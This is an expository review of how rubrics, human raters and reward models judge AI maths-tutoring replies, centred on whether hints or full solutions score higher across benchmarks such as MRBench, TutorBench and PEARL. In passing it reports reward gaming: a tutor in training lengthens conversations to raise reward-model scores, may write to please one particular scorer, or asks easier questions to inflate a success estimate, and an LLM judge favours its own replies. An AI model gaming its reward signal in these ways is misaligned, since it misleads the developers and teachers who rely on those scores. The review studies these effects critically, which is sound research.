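One rater could honestly give all these scores without changing their mind about either reply. If a developer merges the two rubrics, the hint beats the solution 10 to 7. If the developer also counts "complete" three times, the solution wins 11 to 10.

Some rubrics require raters to reward a particular teaching approach even when they disagree with it. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) includes an item on how tutors react to maths errors. A tutor scores 0 for giving the answer or pointing out the error directly, and 1 for asking the student to explain or think again. A rater must give a 0 to a tutor who supplied the answer, even if the rater believes the student needed it.

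Pedagogical rubrics also contradict one another. One rubric item gives no credit for pointing out an error directly, so "You added the 5 when you needed to subtract it" earns nothing on it. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) instead want a good reply to show where the mistake is and outline it.

Rubrics also differ on what counts as revealing the answer. Suppose the tutor replies, "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15. What comes next?" Maurya and colleagues ask only whether a reply reveals the final answer, and this one doesn't. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI tutors teach students from different backgrounds equally well. Its rubric also counts any key intermediate result that the student was supposed to work out, so the same reply reveals the answer under that definition.

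### When the instructions define good scaffolding

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* gave its raters unusually detailed definitions. It compared how human tutors and MWPTutor, an AI tutor that uses GPT-4 within fixed rules to avoid wrong feedback, helped a simulated student with maths word problems. The 35 raters said they had taught, although Prolific, where they were recruited, doesn't verify this. Five raters compared each of 210 pairs of conversations. They saw only the first five turns and didn't know that AI was involved.

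Raters chose the better tutor separately on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding. The instructions defined better scaffolding as "the student is doing most of the work" and gave the example of working out how many kittens 12 cats have if each has two. Asking an open question like "What should we do here?" that led the student to the answer counted as very good scaffolding, and asking a more pointed question counted as good. Telling the student to multiply was bad, and stating the answer was very bad. On this scale, the question about the +5 is good scaffolding and the full working is very bad, so a rater who thought the student needed the full working couldn't express that in the scaffolding rating.

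| Quality | Choices favouring the AI tutor (ties count half) | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 55.5% | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 52.5% | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 56.5% | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding | 55.5% | 0.17 |

The AI tutor's lead was small on every quality, and statistically significant on all but engagement. Raters weren't asked which tutor was better overall, so we can't tell how they would have weighed the qualities against each other. This matters for hints and solutions, because raters were instructed to judge conciseness by picking the tutor making better progress, and giving a full solution makes the fastest progress.

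Raters don't seem to have distinguished between the four definitions. One rater's answers on different qualities agreed more closely than different raters' answers on the same quality. This suggests that raters' general impression of each tutor influenced their answers more than the wording of the definitions did, as Müller and colleagues found with recommendation chatbots.

The human tutors and the raters may also have understood scaffolding differently. The tutors labelled each message they wrote by its purpose, and the study counts the labels "focus" and "probing" as scaffolding. On a scale from −5 to 5, the AI tutor's average lead on scaffolding was 0.18 when the excerpt contained one such message and 1.28 when it contained three. The human tutors therefore did worse on scaffolding when they tried to do more of it. The research team could not explain the result. The raters may have followed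 the kitten example and preferred open questions to pointed ones, or the human tutors' questions may have been poor.

Three language models given the same definitions preferred the AI tutor far more strongly than people did. GPT-4o preferred the AI tutor's scaffolding in 153 pairs and the human tutor's in 9, and changed its answer with the order of the conversations in the other 48. The team warns that language models may favour text written by language models. Whether or not this bias explains the difference, the written definitions alone did not determine the result.

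The study is weak evidence about whether raters prefer hints to solutions. The project that hired the human tutors had also urged them not to give answers directly, so raters were mostly comparing two tutors that avoided giving answers.

### Describing a reply and judging it

Maurya and colleagues separate what a reply does from whether that is good. Their benchmark, MRBench, contains 192 conversations that end with a student making a maths mistake or showing confusion, and 1,596 replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Annotators labelled each reply on eight dimensions:

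- whether it recognises the mistake
- whether it shows where the mistake is
- whether it reveals the final answer
- whether it gives correct and relevant guidance
- whether it makes clear what the student should do next
- whether it is consistent with what the student wrote
- whether its tone is encouraging, neutral or offensive
- whether it sounds natural

The team then named a preferred label for each dimension. For revealing the answer, the preferred label was "no". The annotators only had to decide whether a reply revealed the answer, not whether it should have.

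The four annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science. The team did not require teaching experience, reasoning that annotators needed only to understand school maths and judge replies as a potential user of the tutor would. After training, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 in a pilot and 0.71 on the 40 conversations that two of them labelled independently.

Because the labels are separate, a reader who disagrees with the preferred ones can combine them differently. The last column below, for example, gives equal weight to withholding the answer and to guidance.

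| Tutor | Withheld the final answer | Gave correct, relevant guidance | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human tutors | 80.0% | 11.7% | 45.8% |
| Expert human tutors | 90.6% | 67.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 53.1% | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.7% | 77.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its replies, and Maurya and colleagues conclude that it is a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. It scores nine percentage points above the expert human tutors on guidance alone, but 14 points below them when withholding the answer is given equal weight. Both calculations use the same annotator labels, so the difference comes entirely from the value placed on withholding. These models are long out of date, but the weighting would also change how newer models compare if they differ in how often they reveal answers.

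Novice tutors withheld the answer in 80% of their replies but seldom gave useful guidance. A reply such as "this is a good try" doesn't reveal the answer, but it barely helps the learner. A rubric item that penalizes revealing the answer therefore doesn't reward hints over replies like this one unless another item requires the reply to help.

MRBench also uses the same preferred label for every problem. GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 74% of the short primary-school conversations and 34% of the longer middle-school ones. Many of the primary-school mistakes involve a single multiplication or addition, where it is hard to help much without giving the result. An educator might excuse revealing the answer to 5 × 6 more readily than the answer to a five-step problem, but both count against the tutor in MRBench.

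### Hints that score badly on a pedagogical rubric

Writing a new rubric for every student can allow for such differences. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues) does this for 1,490 samples from high-school science, maths and computing, 828 of which include images of a student's work. For each sample, experts composed an ideal reply and then listed what it should contain, producing 15,220 criteria in total, or about ten per sample. The experts had at least a bachelor's degree and either tutoring or professional experience in the subject, so some may never have taught.

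Critical criteria have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. A serious fault, such as revealing the final answer when the student needs a hint, can have a weight of −5. The score for a reply is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the reply) / (sum of the positive weights)

This is a far heavier penalty than the one for revealing the correct answer in Petukhova and Kochmar's provisional score.

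Even so, the formula doesn't always favour a hint. In one sample, a student is stuck calculating a mean and a standard deviation, and the system instruction asks for a hint that doesn't give the full answer. The paper shows three criteria for this sample. A reply loses 5 points for revealing the final answer, 2.74, gains 1 point for clear formatting, and gains 5 for explaining that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units.

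Among well-formatted replies, one that explains every step but leaves out the number scores 6 out of 6 on these three criteria, while a full solution scores 1. A hint that only asks whether the student's mean includes all five groups also scores 1, because it never reaches the square root. A teacher might save the square root for a later message, but TutorBench scores only one message.

The results for ChatGPT's study mode suggest that this problem is common. OpenAI wrote study mode's instructions with the help of teachers so that it would guide students. Study mode scored 46.94% on TutorBench, while GPT-5 without it scored 55.33%. Srinivasa and colleagues explain that study mode often gives a partial reply ending in a question, which meets fewer criteria. They acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't suit such replies. Study mode's complete replies also scored lower because they were shorter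 and covered less. The comparison isn't exact, since the team could only use study mode through its website and couldn't give it the benchmark's system instructions.

The most recent scores found are from September 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.65%, just ahead of GPT-5. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025), a summary published by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, swaps the top two scores. The order hardly matters, because the gap is smaller than the margin of error. The scores are low partly because the team kept only samples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%.

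The ranking changes if we count only the samples that call for hints. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning then leads with about 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls to about 50%, level with the lowest of the ten models charted. Gemini leads overall because it scored about 66% on assessing students' work. Which model ranks first on TutorBench therefore depends on how much of the test is about hints, which the designers set when they divided the samples evenly among three tasks.

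### Can a rubric replace teaching experience?

People who have never taught might apply a rubric as well as teachers do if it states clearly enough what to look for. Studies so far have only partly tested this, because most report whether raters agreed with one another but not whether non-teachers agreed with teachers.

| Study | Raters | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Three researchers in AI for education | Four workshops | Alpha of 0.81 to 1.00 |
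| *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* | Two graduate students in education | Training session with 20 practice replies | Intraclass correlation of 0.78 |
| Maurya and colleagues | Four computer science postgraduates | Training and a quiz | Kappa of 0.71 |
| *Educators' Perceptions* | 35 people reporting teaching experience | Written instructions | Kappa of 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Two university students | Written rubric | Correlation of 0.15 |

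The last row comes from *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025). At each of 50 points in maths tutoring conversations, two student volunteers from universities scored replies from a human tutor, GPT-4o and a smaller model trained by the team. The rubric covered accuracy, progress, identifying the error, giving a strategic hint, withholding the final answer and encouragement. Each student gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 10.

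The two students gave the trained model an average of 8.55, GPT-4o 8.07 and the human tutors 7.36. Their scores correlated with each other at only 0.15, which is too weak to show that they applied the same standard. The team suggests that they valued the rubric's six qualities differently. The rubric didn't weight the qualities, so one student may have cared most about hints and the other about encouragement.

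The statistics in the table measure different things, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but agreement seems more closely related to preparation and narrow questions than to teaching experience. Computer scientists who had trained together agreed well on whether a reply revealed the answer, while teachers with only written instructions often disagreed about which tutor scaffolded better. Coyne and colleagues found low agreement among experienced teachers on most of their criteria for grammar feedback. Some of that low agreement reflects alpha's sensitivity to rare ratings, because the teachers almost never marked a comment as insufficient on two of the criteria.

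Zhao and colleagues reached high agreement with three annotators who had each worked on AI in education for at least two years. In four workshops, the annotators labelled tutoring replies independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rubric. With the final rubric, they labelled 180 tutor messages without discussion and reached an alpha of 0.93 on whether the tutor leaked the answer and 0.81 on whether it scaffolded the next step. The team appears to have refined the rubric on the same 180 messages, so agreement on new conversations could well be lower. It is also unclear whether people who missed the workshops could reach similar agreement from the written rubric alone.

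Small changes in wording can still reverse a label. The annotators' version of this rubric does not count a question or a hint at the direction of reasoning as leakage. The LLM judge's stricter version counts hints so specific that only one next thought is possible, and instructs the judge to assume leakage when in doubt. "What must you do to both sides to remove the +5?" passes under the first version and probably fails under the second. The judge and the annotators agreed fairly well on this item (0.87), but a tutor trained on the judge's labels might learn to avoid useful hints.

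High agreement also doesn't show that a label reflects good teaching. Two people can agree that a reply reveals the answer without knowing whether revealing it would help the student at that point. TutorBench leaves that decision to the experts who write the criteria, and its LLM judge decides only whether each criterion applies. The judge agreed with human experts 78% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75% of the time. Writing the rubric therefore still requires expertise, even if non-teachers or a language model can apply it.

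*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) comes closest to giving one rubric to people with different amounts of experience. Four undergraduate tutors and four PhD-student tutors rated replies to students' maths mistakes, using the same definitions of usefulness, caring and sounding human. Each undergraduate rated 20 conversations, and each PhD student rated all 40. This design can compare junior tutors with senior ones, but it can't show how crowd workers would apply the same definitions, because all the raters had tutored.

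No study appears to have asked the same people to choose between hints and solutions under two different rubrics. The closest is Phung and colleagues' study of programming hints, in which experts reversed their verdict on 16 hints after the team added criteria. The team had picked those hints because they seemed to miss something, so the size of the change isn't typical. But the same experts rated the same hints both times, so this is the clearest evidence that written criteria can change what experts reward.

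### If the rubric forbids answers, can it show that raters prefer hints?

Much of this evidence is arguably circular. If the instructions describe revealing the answer as very bad, raters who mark down replies that reveal it show only that they can follow instructions. The item in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* can't show whether raters prefer hints, because they aren't allowed to give a point to a tutor who states the answer. The same is true of the −5 in TutorBench and the preferred label in MRBench.

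Scoring can be even more circular when a language model does it. Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4o their rubric when it wrote tutoring replies, then had it score replies against the same rubric. It gave its own replies an average of 9.40 out of 10 and the human tutors' replies 6.97. The tutors had never seen the rubric. On the smaller sample that the two university students rated, the gap was only 0.71 points.

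The team also used GPT-4o's rubric scores to train its own tutor. It averaged each reply's rubric score with another model's estimate of the chance that the student would answer the next question correctly. When one reply scored clearly higher than another, the two became a training pair, with the higher-scoring reply marked as preferred. No person chose between the replies in any of the 9,662 pairs.

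Defenders of rubrics can answer that raters without one also apply a standard, but nobody else can inspect it. A teacher who picks the better reply may be rewarding hints, politeness or length. With a written rubric, others can see that one team counts 3x = 15 as revealing the answer and another doesn't, and can argue about which is right. They can also recalculate the results, as with GPT-4 in MRBench, if the developers publish the separate labels and not just a total.

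This answer is convincing if the claim is that a tutor meets a stated standard. A school that wants a tutor to withhold answers can reasonably test for that, whatever raters would have preferred. But it doesn't support the claim that educators prefer hints. That requires evidence from raters who are free to favor replies that give the solution, such as the role-players who praised LearnLM for not simply giving them the answer.

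Some results obtained with a rubric are informative because its design did not guarantee them. MRBench found that novice tutors withheld answers but still gave poor guidance, which its preferred labels did not guarantee. TutorBench penalised revealed answers, yet a tutor designed to withhold them did worse than one that wasn't.

No rubric can settle whether hints deserve the reward, because that depends on what students learn. Scarlatos and colleagues tried to add an outside measure by estimating whether the student's next answer would be correct. When they gave this estimate more weight in training, the tutor's rubric scores generally fell, so the two measures do not duplicate each other. But the students were simulated, and a tutor can raise the chance of a correct answer by asking an easier question. In one example, the trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

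Developers can also check a pedagogical metric against the ratings of educators who don't know what it rewards. In *The learner who does not learn*, 31 educators rated 38 cases of an AI tutor's teaching plans in two rounds several weeks apart. Between rounds, the team replaced some plans with ones from a fine-tuned version of the tutor. The educators saw a neutral description of the tutor's five types of decision, and didn't know about the metric or which plans had changed. The paper's subtitle describes a case in which "optimizing a pedagogical metric degrades LLM tutoring", which a developer who looked only at the metric could have mistaken for progress.

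## Do reward models trained on educators' judgments prefer different replies?

Reward models trained on educators' judgments should prefer different replies if educators and generalists choose differently, because a reward model learns from the choices in its training data. But no published study appears to have trained two reward models on the same tutoring replies, one with educators' choices and one with generalists'. The three specialised reward models described below learned mostly from written criteria or from labels that a language model produced. Two of the teams used teachers mainly to test the result.

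Google's first LearnLM team, Jurenka and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that they had put off building a reward model for teaching because they thought education lacked a good measure of success. They considered reward modelling and reinforcement learning the most promising ingredients of a good AI tutor, but such training needs that measure. Research on teaching supports many different methods. One review of only nine sources produced thirty principles of instruction, which a tutor could combine and time in many ways. Much of the evidence also comes from small groups of similar students, so it may not apply to others.

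A rater comparing two tutoring replies may be choosing between two defensible ways to teach, and Google's educators often disagreed. Google's team also had not decided whether to ask learners, educators or both to rate replies. It trained its tutor on example conversations instead, giving extra weight to a small set that teachers had helped write. The team thought this put its tutor at a serious disadvantage, because the ordinary models it was tested against had been trained with reinforcement learning, though not for teaching.

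### What happens when two groups' labels are pooled

The choice between learners, educators and generalists matters because a developer who mixes their labels gets a single score for each reply. Suppose again that educators choose the hint 80% of the time and attentive generalists choose it 30% of the time. If educators supply a share e of the labels, the pool chooses the hint with probability

P(hint) = 0.8e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.3 + 0.5e

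When educators supply 10% of the labels, 35% of all labels favor the hint. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the hint a reward about 0.62 lower than the solution's, since ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62.

| Educators' share of labels | Pool chooses the hint | Fitted reward, hint minus solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 10% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |

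The reward model's preference switches away from the solution when educators supply 40% of the labels. Below that share, recruiting more educators narrows the solution's lead, but training still pushes the tutor towards solutions. A developer who can only afford 10% educator labels could get the same effect as a share above 40% by counting each of those labels more than six times.

The threshold depends on how far apart the groups are. If generalists chose the hint 45% of the time, educators would need to supply only about 14% of the labels. If generalists already chose it more than half the time, as Petukhova and Kochmar's computer scientists probably would, adding educators' labels would only strengthen an existing preference for hints.

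Pooling also hides the disagreement. At a 40% share, the two replies get equal scores, just as they would if every rater had been undecided. Training a tutor on those scores favors neither reply, although most people in each group had a clear preference.

### How an instruction lets one model learn both preferences

A reward model can learn both preferences if something in its input shows which one applies. The input already includes the conversation, so a developer can add a system instruction at the start of it. Suppose raters choose the hint 80% of the time when the instruction is to guide the student without giving the answer, and 30% of the time when the instruction is to show full working. The best fit is now two reward differences:

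r(hint, "guide") − r(solution, "guide") = ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39

r(hint, "show working") − r(solution, "show working") = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

For the same student and the same replies, the instruction changes which reply scores higher. The number of labels collected under each instruction no longer determines which reply that is, as long as the reward model has enough of each to learn from. Even if only 10% of the labels come from "guide" conversations, the model can learn to score hints higher in those conversations.

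Google took this approach in *LearnLM*. After the first report, schools, companies and others told the team that good tutoring varies so much by age, subject, culture and product that the right behaviour in one setting may be wrong in another. The team decided to let teachers and developers specify the behaviour and to train the model to follow their instructions, which avoids choosing one definition of good teaching for everyone.

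The team began each example conversation with a different instruction describing its teaching. Vague instructions were harmful because the model learned to ignore any instruction that didn't help it predict the tutor's next message. The team also began each conversation in the preference data with a different instruction, and raters judged how well replies followed it.

Google also mixed this material into all three stages of Gemini's own training: the example conversations, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In most general conversations, a user who asks a question wants the answer, so labels that reward hints could conflict with the rest of the data. The teaching instruction distinguishes tutoring from general conversation, so a student who opens a chatbot without one may still get the answer directly, as Google intended.

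This method separates labels by situation but not by the group of people who gave them. If educators and generalists interpret the same instruction differently, the method still pools their labels for that instruction. One of the paper's example instructions, "You are a knowledgeable writing coach", leaves much more room for such disagreement than another, which tells the tutor to change topic after three correct answers.

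It therefore still matters who the raters were, but the paper calls them only "raters" when it describes the training. It doesn't say how many there were, what teaching experience they had or how Google recruited them. It does describe in detail the pedagogy experts who evaluated the finished tutor, but readers can't assume that the raters were the same kind of people.

Teaching experience may matter little for what the team calls hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", though raters would still have to decide whether a reply that gives 3x = 15 counts as revealing it. Experience probably matters more for softer instructions about style or when to help. The team says preference data improved the tutor because the labels captured subtle differences in how an instruction was interpreted over a long conversation. If so, the raters were using judgment, and teachers might have judged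 the replies differently.

### Telling an expert's reply from a novice's

University researchers have published more detail about the smaller reward models they have built. For *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained one to score how well a reply guides a student through a maths problem. They tested it on 482 examples in which a novice tutor had replied to a student online. An experienced teacher had then identified the student's type of error, chosen a strategy for addressing it and rewritten the reply. The reward model scored the teacher's version higher in 84% of the examples.

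General reward models did only slightly better than chance on this test, although they had scored well on comparisons of ordinary chatbot replies. Language models prompted as judges scored below 70%, even when the prompt listed the teaching criteria. Macina and colleagues suggest that what makes a chat reply better is fundamentally different from what makes a teaching reply better. General reward models may also have done poorly because tutors' messages are short and informal, unlike most of the replies the models were trained on.

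The team used rules to pick the preferred replies in the training data, rather than asking teachers to choose. In MRBench, the benchmark that postgraduate computer scientists labelled, the team gave each reply a point for every desirable label and preferred the reply with more points. The team also used conversations in which teachers had tutored simulated students, and counted a reply as good if it probed the student's understanding and bad if it contained part of the solution. The model's preference for hints therefore comes partly from the researchers' rules.

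The source of the data mattered more than the amount. Training on 22,000 examples generated automatically from worked solutions gave 60% accuracy. Training on the 4,500 examples from MRBench gave 80%, and adding the teachers' conversations, for 8,100 examples in total, raised it to 84%. The team picked the final model by its accuracy on this same test, so 84% is probably a little too high.

The test is also fairly easy. Petukhova and Kochmar point out that the novices' replies are often generic remarks such as "try again" or "check your answer". *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared replies to the same student and found that novices' replies scored well below the others, while experts' replies scored above the others. A model can do well by recognising that "try again" is less helpful than a specific question, without learning anything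 about hints and solutions.

Macina and colleagues say that novices tend to correct mistakes by giving away the answer, which would make the test more relevant to whether the model prefers hints to solutions. But in MRBench, novices withheld the final answer in 80% of their replies. If the test replies are similar, a reward model could wrongly favour every reply that reveals the answer and still score 80% by getting the other pairs right. The model's 84% score is therefore weak evidence that it ranks hints above solutions, though it is good evidence that the model can recognise useful help.

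### Matching the choices of trained annotators

Petukhova and Kochmar built a harder test from pairs of replies that were often close in quality. Their four annotators wrote a labelling guide together after a first round of choices. It ranks six qualities in order of importance:

1. The reply is factually correct, relevant and consistent with what the student said.
2. It identifies the mistake and where it is.
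3. It helps the student step by step, with questions or hints, unless these have already failed.
4. It addresses the student's main misconception.
5. It does not reveal the final answer.
6. It is clear and follows from what the student wrote.

The guide puts withholding the answer only fifth and allows a tutor to give the result of an intermediate step. A reply such as "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15. What comes next?" would be acceptable.

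Petukhova and Kochmar used the annotators' choices only for testing. They started with 337 pairs and inferred more by assuming that if reply A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C, which produced 414 pairs. For training, they derived 2,979 pairs from their provisional weighted scores for MRBench replies. The other 11,346 training pairs, most of the total, came from Claude Sonnet 4, which rewrote replies to be better or worse on particular qualities. Two annotators checked a sample of the rewritten pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings.

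| Reward model | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general model | 64% |
| RewardAnything, a general model given a written principle | 68% |
| Macina and colleagues' model | 69% |
| Petukhova and Kochmar's best model | 74% |

The specialised models have a much smaller lead here than on the expert-and-novice test. Macina and colleagues' model scored 83% on the 181 expert-and-novice pairs that Petukhova and Kochmar put together, but 69% on this one. Even the 69% may be too high, because the model had trained on MRBench and may have seen some of the test replies.

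RewardAnything takes as input a written description of what makes a reply better. Petukhova and Kochmar's description asked for replies that guide the student with step-by-step hints "instead of giving the final answer". With this description, RewardAnything did about as well as the model that Macina and colleagues had trained specifically for tutoring, so a written description may replace some of the specialised training. We can't tell how much the description helped, since Petukhova and Kochmar report no result for RewardAnything without it.

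The best model's 74% accuracy is also less certain than it seems. The team trained the same small base model on 17 mixtures of data and tested each version on the same 414 pairs, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Two mixtures reached 74%, but when the team used them to train two larger base models, accuracy was between 68% and 70%. The improvement over the model trained only on weighted scores was statistically significant, but some of it probably came from picking the best of many results.

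For one mixture, the team added 578 pairs in which the worse reply differed by revealing the answer. Accuracy was 67% with these pairs and 68% without them, so teaching the model to mark down revealed answers didn't bring it closer to the annotators' choices. This fits the annotators' guide, in which several other qualities matter more. Both of the best mixtures instead included added pairs in which the better reply dealt more precisely with the student's mistake.

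Petukhova and Kochmar also read some of the best model's choices and found that it more often picked replies that guided the student's reasoning, while the model trained only on weighted scores sometimes favoured replies that revealed the final answer. They give no counts, but this is the clearest example here of training data affecting which tutoring replies a reward model prefers.

Overall accuracy can hide such changes. A model trained only on weighted scores and one trained only on Claude's rewritten pairs agreed with the annotators 68% and 69% of the time, but only about 30% of their mistakes overlapped, so they must have chosen different replies in at least a third of the pairs. Reward models trained on educators' and generalists' choices could also be equally accurate and still produce tutors that behave differently.

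None of this shows what teachers would choose. Petukhova and Kochmar say that teachers with different philosophies, or students of different ages, might rank the six qualities differently.

### Matching teachers' choices

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models against teachers' judgments. They trained an AI maths tutor with a reward model that scores whole conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and not revealing the answer too early. To check this model, they had two experienced teachers independently compare 300 pairs of conversations, then discuss their disagreements. Both conversations in a pair had the same problem and the same kind of simulated student.

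| Model choosing between conversations | Agreement with the teachers |
|---|---|
| PEARL's reward model | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, from which the team trained PEARL's reward model | 54.7% |
| Macina and colleagues' model | 50.7% |

PEARL's reward model agreed with the teachers most often, although it was trained without teachers' labels. Its training data was about 803,000 examples that Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, had scored and explained. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-32B's agreement with the teachers from 54.7% to 82.0%. A developer can therefore train a reward model to match two teachers' choices fairly closely without using any teacher's labels, but still needs teachers to measure the agreement.

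The lead over GPT-5.1 is 11 pairs out of 300 and could be due to chance. It is also hard to tell how much room for improvement remains without knowing how often the two teachers agreed before their discussion.

Chang and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference between the scores another language model had given the two conversations. PEARL's reward model agreed with the teachers on 94.3% of the pairs with large differences, but on only 69.3% of the closest pairs. GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 68.0% of the closest pairs. A good hint and a good solution might often have close scores, so the overall figure probably overstates how well these models predict teachers' choices between the two.

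Macina and colleagues' model did no better than guessing on this test. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model was trained to score a tutor's next message rather than a whole conversation. But its results on the three tests (84%, 69% and about 51%) show that accuracy on one kind of tutoring judgment may not carry over to another. A good published score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will match the preferences of the teachers who will use the tutor.

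PEARL's criteria also allow a tutor to explain if the student has tried enough, remains stuck or asks for it, but penalise revealing the answer before the student has had a fair chance to think. A conversation that ends before the tutoring is complete gets no reward, so a tutor can't earn a high score by giving hints without finishing the tutoring.

### Does a better reward model produce a better tutor?

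A reward model's agreement with teachers on existing conversations doesn't guarantee that teachers will like a tutor trained with it, because training can exploit the reward model's flaws. In PEARL's training, for example, the tutor's conversations grew from an average of 6.8 rounds before reinforcement learning with the reward model to 16.7 after it, and the reward model gave them much higher scores for guidance and for encouraging reflection. The team then added a penalty for long conversations, which brought the average down to 6.9 rounds and lowered the guidance score but raised the overall score. Without the penalty, the reward model had rewarded, or at least did not penalise, the kind of prolonged tutoring that teachers in the UK trial often cut short.

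Teachers then compared the finished tutor with other models without knowing which was which. The table shows their preferences beside two automatic scores, one from PEARL's reward model and one from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was not used in training. In the last column, a tie counts as half a win.

| Tutor | PEARL's reward model, average | Gemini-3.1-Pro, average | Gemini-3.1-Pro, not leaking the answer | Teachers preferring PEARL to this tutor |
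|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | 76.5 | – |
| Its base model | 79.6 | 69.1 | 41.1 | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 41.2% |

The teachers preferred the trained tutor, PEARL, to its base model about two-thirds of the time. But PEARL's reward model scored PEARL slightly above GPT-5.1, while the teachers preferred GPT-5.1. One explanation is that PEARL had learned to write replies that this particular reward model scores highly. The two scores differ by only 1.1 points, so a small error could also have reversed the order.

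The teachers chose GPT-5.1 more often than PEARL, even though it scored far worse on not leaking the answer. It scored better on accuracy, on adapting to the student and on presenting a manageable amount of information. The teachers apparently valued some combination of these qualities more than strict withholding. This is consistent with the law professors' choices and with the annotators' guide, in which withholding the answer comes fifth. The comparison can't isolate the effect of withholding, because the tutors differed in many ways.

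MathTutorBench uses its reward model to test tutors, reporting how often the model scores a tutor's reply above a human teacher's. *Sherpa*'s training raised this figure from 33.1% to 72.0% for replies to students' mistakes. High school teachers also preferred the trained tutor to its base model. Their preference makes the improvement more convincing, particularly because the reward model did so poorly on PEARL's pairs.

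The automatic score alone can be misleading. In the original MathTutorBench results, a Llama model with three billion parameters and LearnLM both scored 64% on short conversations, but on longer ones the Llama model scored 45% and LearnLM scored 66%. The Llama model may have been good at asking questions that suit a first reply but poor at deciding what to do next. Macina and colleagues warn that training AI tutors to raise this score could make their tutoring worse.

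All of these scores also omit what the student does next, and Neagu and colleagues argue that such tests wrongly assume students will accept the tutor's guidance.

The evidence on LearnLM covers only the finished tutor, because Google published no test of how well its reward model agreed with teachers. Experts modestly preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that result reflects the added example conversations as well as the preference data, so it can't show what the raters' choices contributed.

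### Educators' part in commercial study modes

Developers can also use educators' judgment without training a reward model on it. For example, teachers helped OpenAI write the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, but we can't infer from this who rated the replies that OpenAI used to train the underlying model.

The effect of such instructions depends on the model. Macina and colleagues gave several models a detailed teaching prompt from Google's first LearnLM project. On short conversations, GPT-4o's replies beat the human teachers' replies 50% of the time with a simple prompt and 82% with the detailed one. The small Llama model's win rate barely changed, from 64% to 63%. These models are old, but the difference between them explains why Google trained its models to follow teaching instructions instead of relying on the instructions alone.

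Google says it added some of the LearnLM data to Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and later built LearnLM's teaching capabilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro. So people's judgments about whether replies followed teaching instructions have probably influenced a general chatbot that many students use. Google doesn't say in its account of the training how many of those people had taught.

A developer that says it worked with educators may mean that teachers wrote the instructions, wrote example conversations, labelled preference data or tested the finished tutor. A reward model learns from educators' choices only if educators labelled the preference data.
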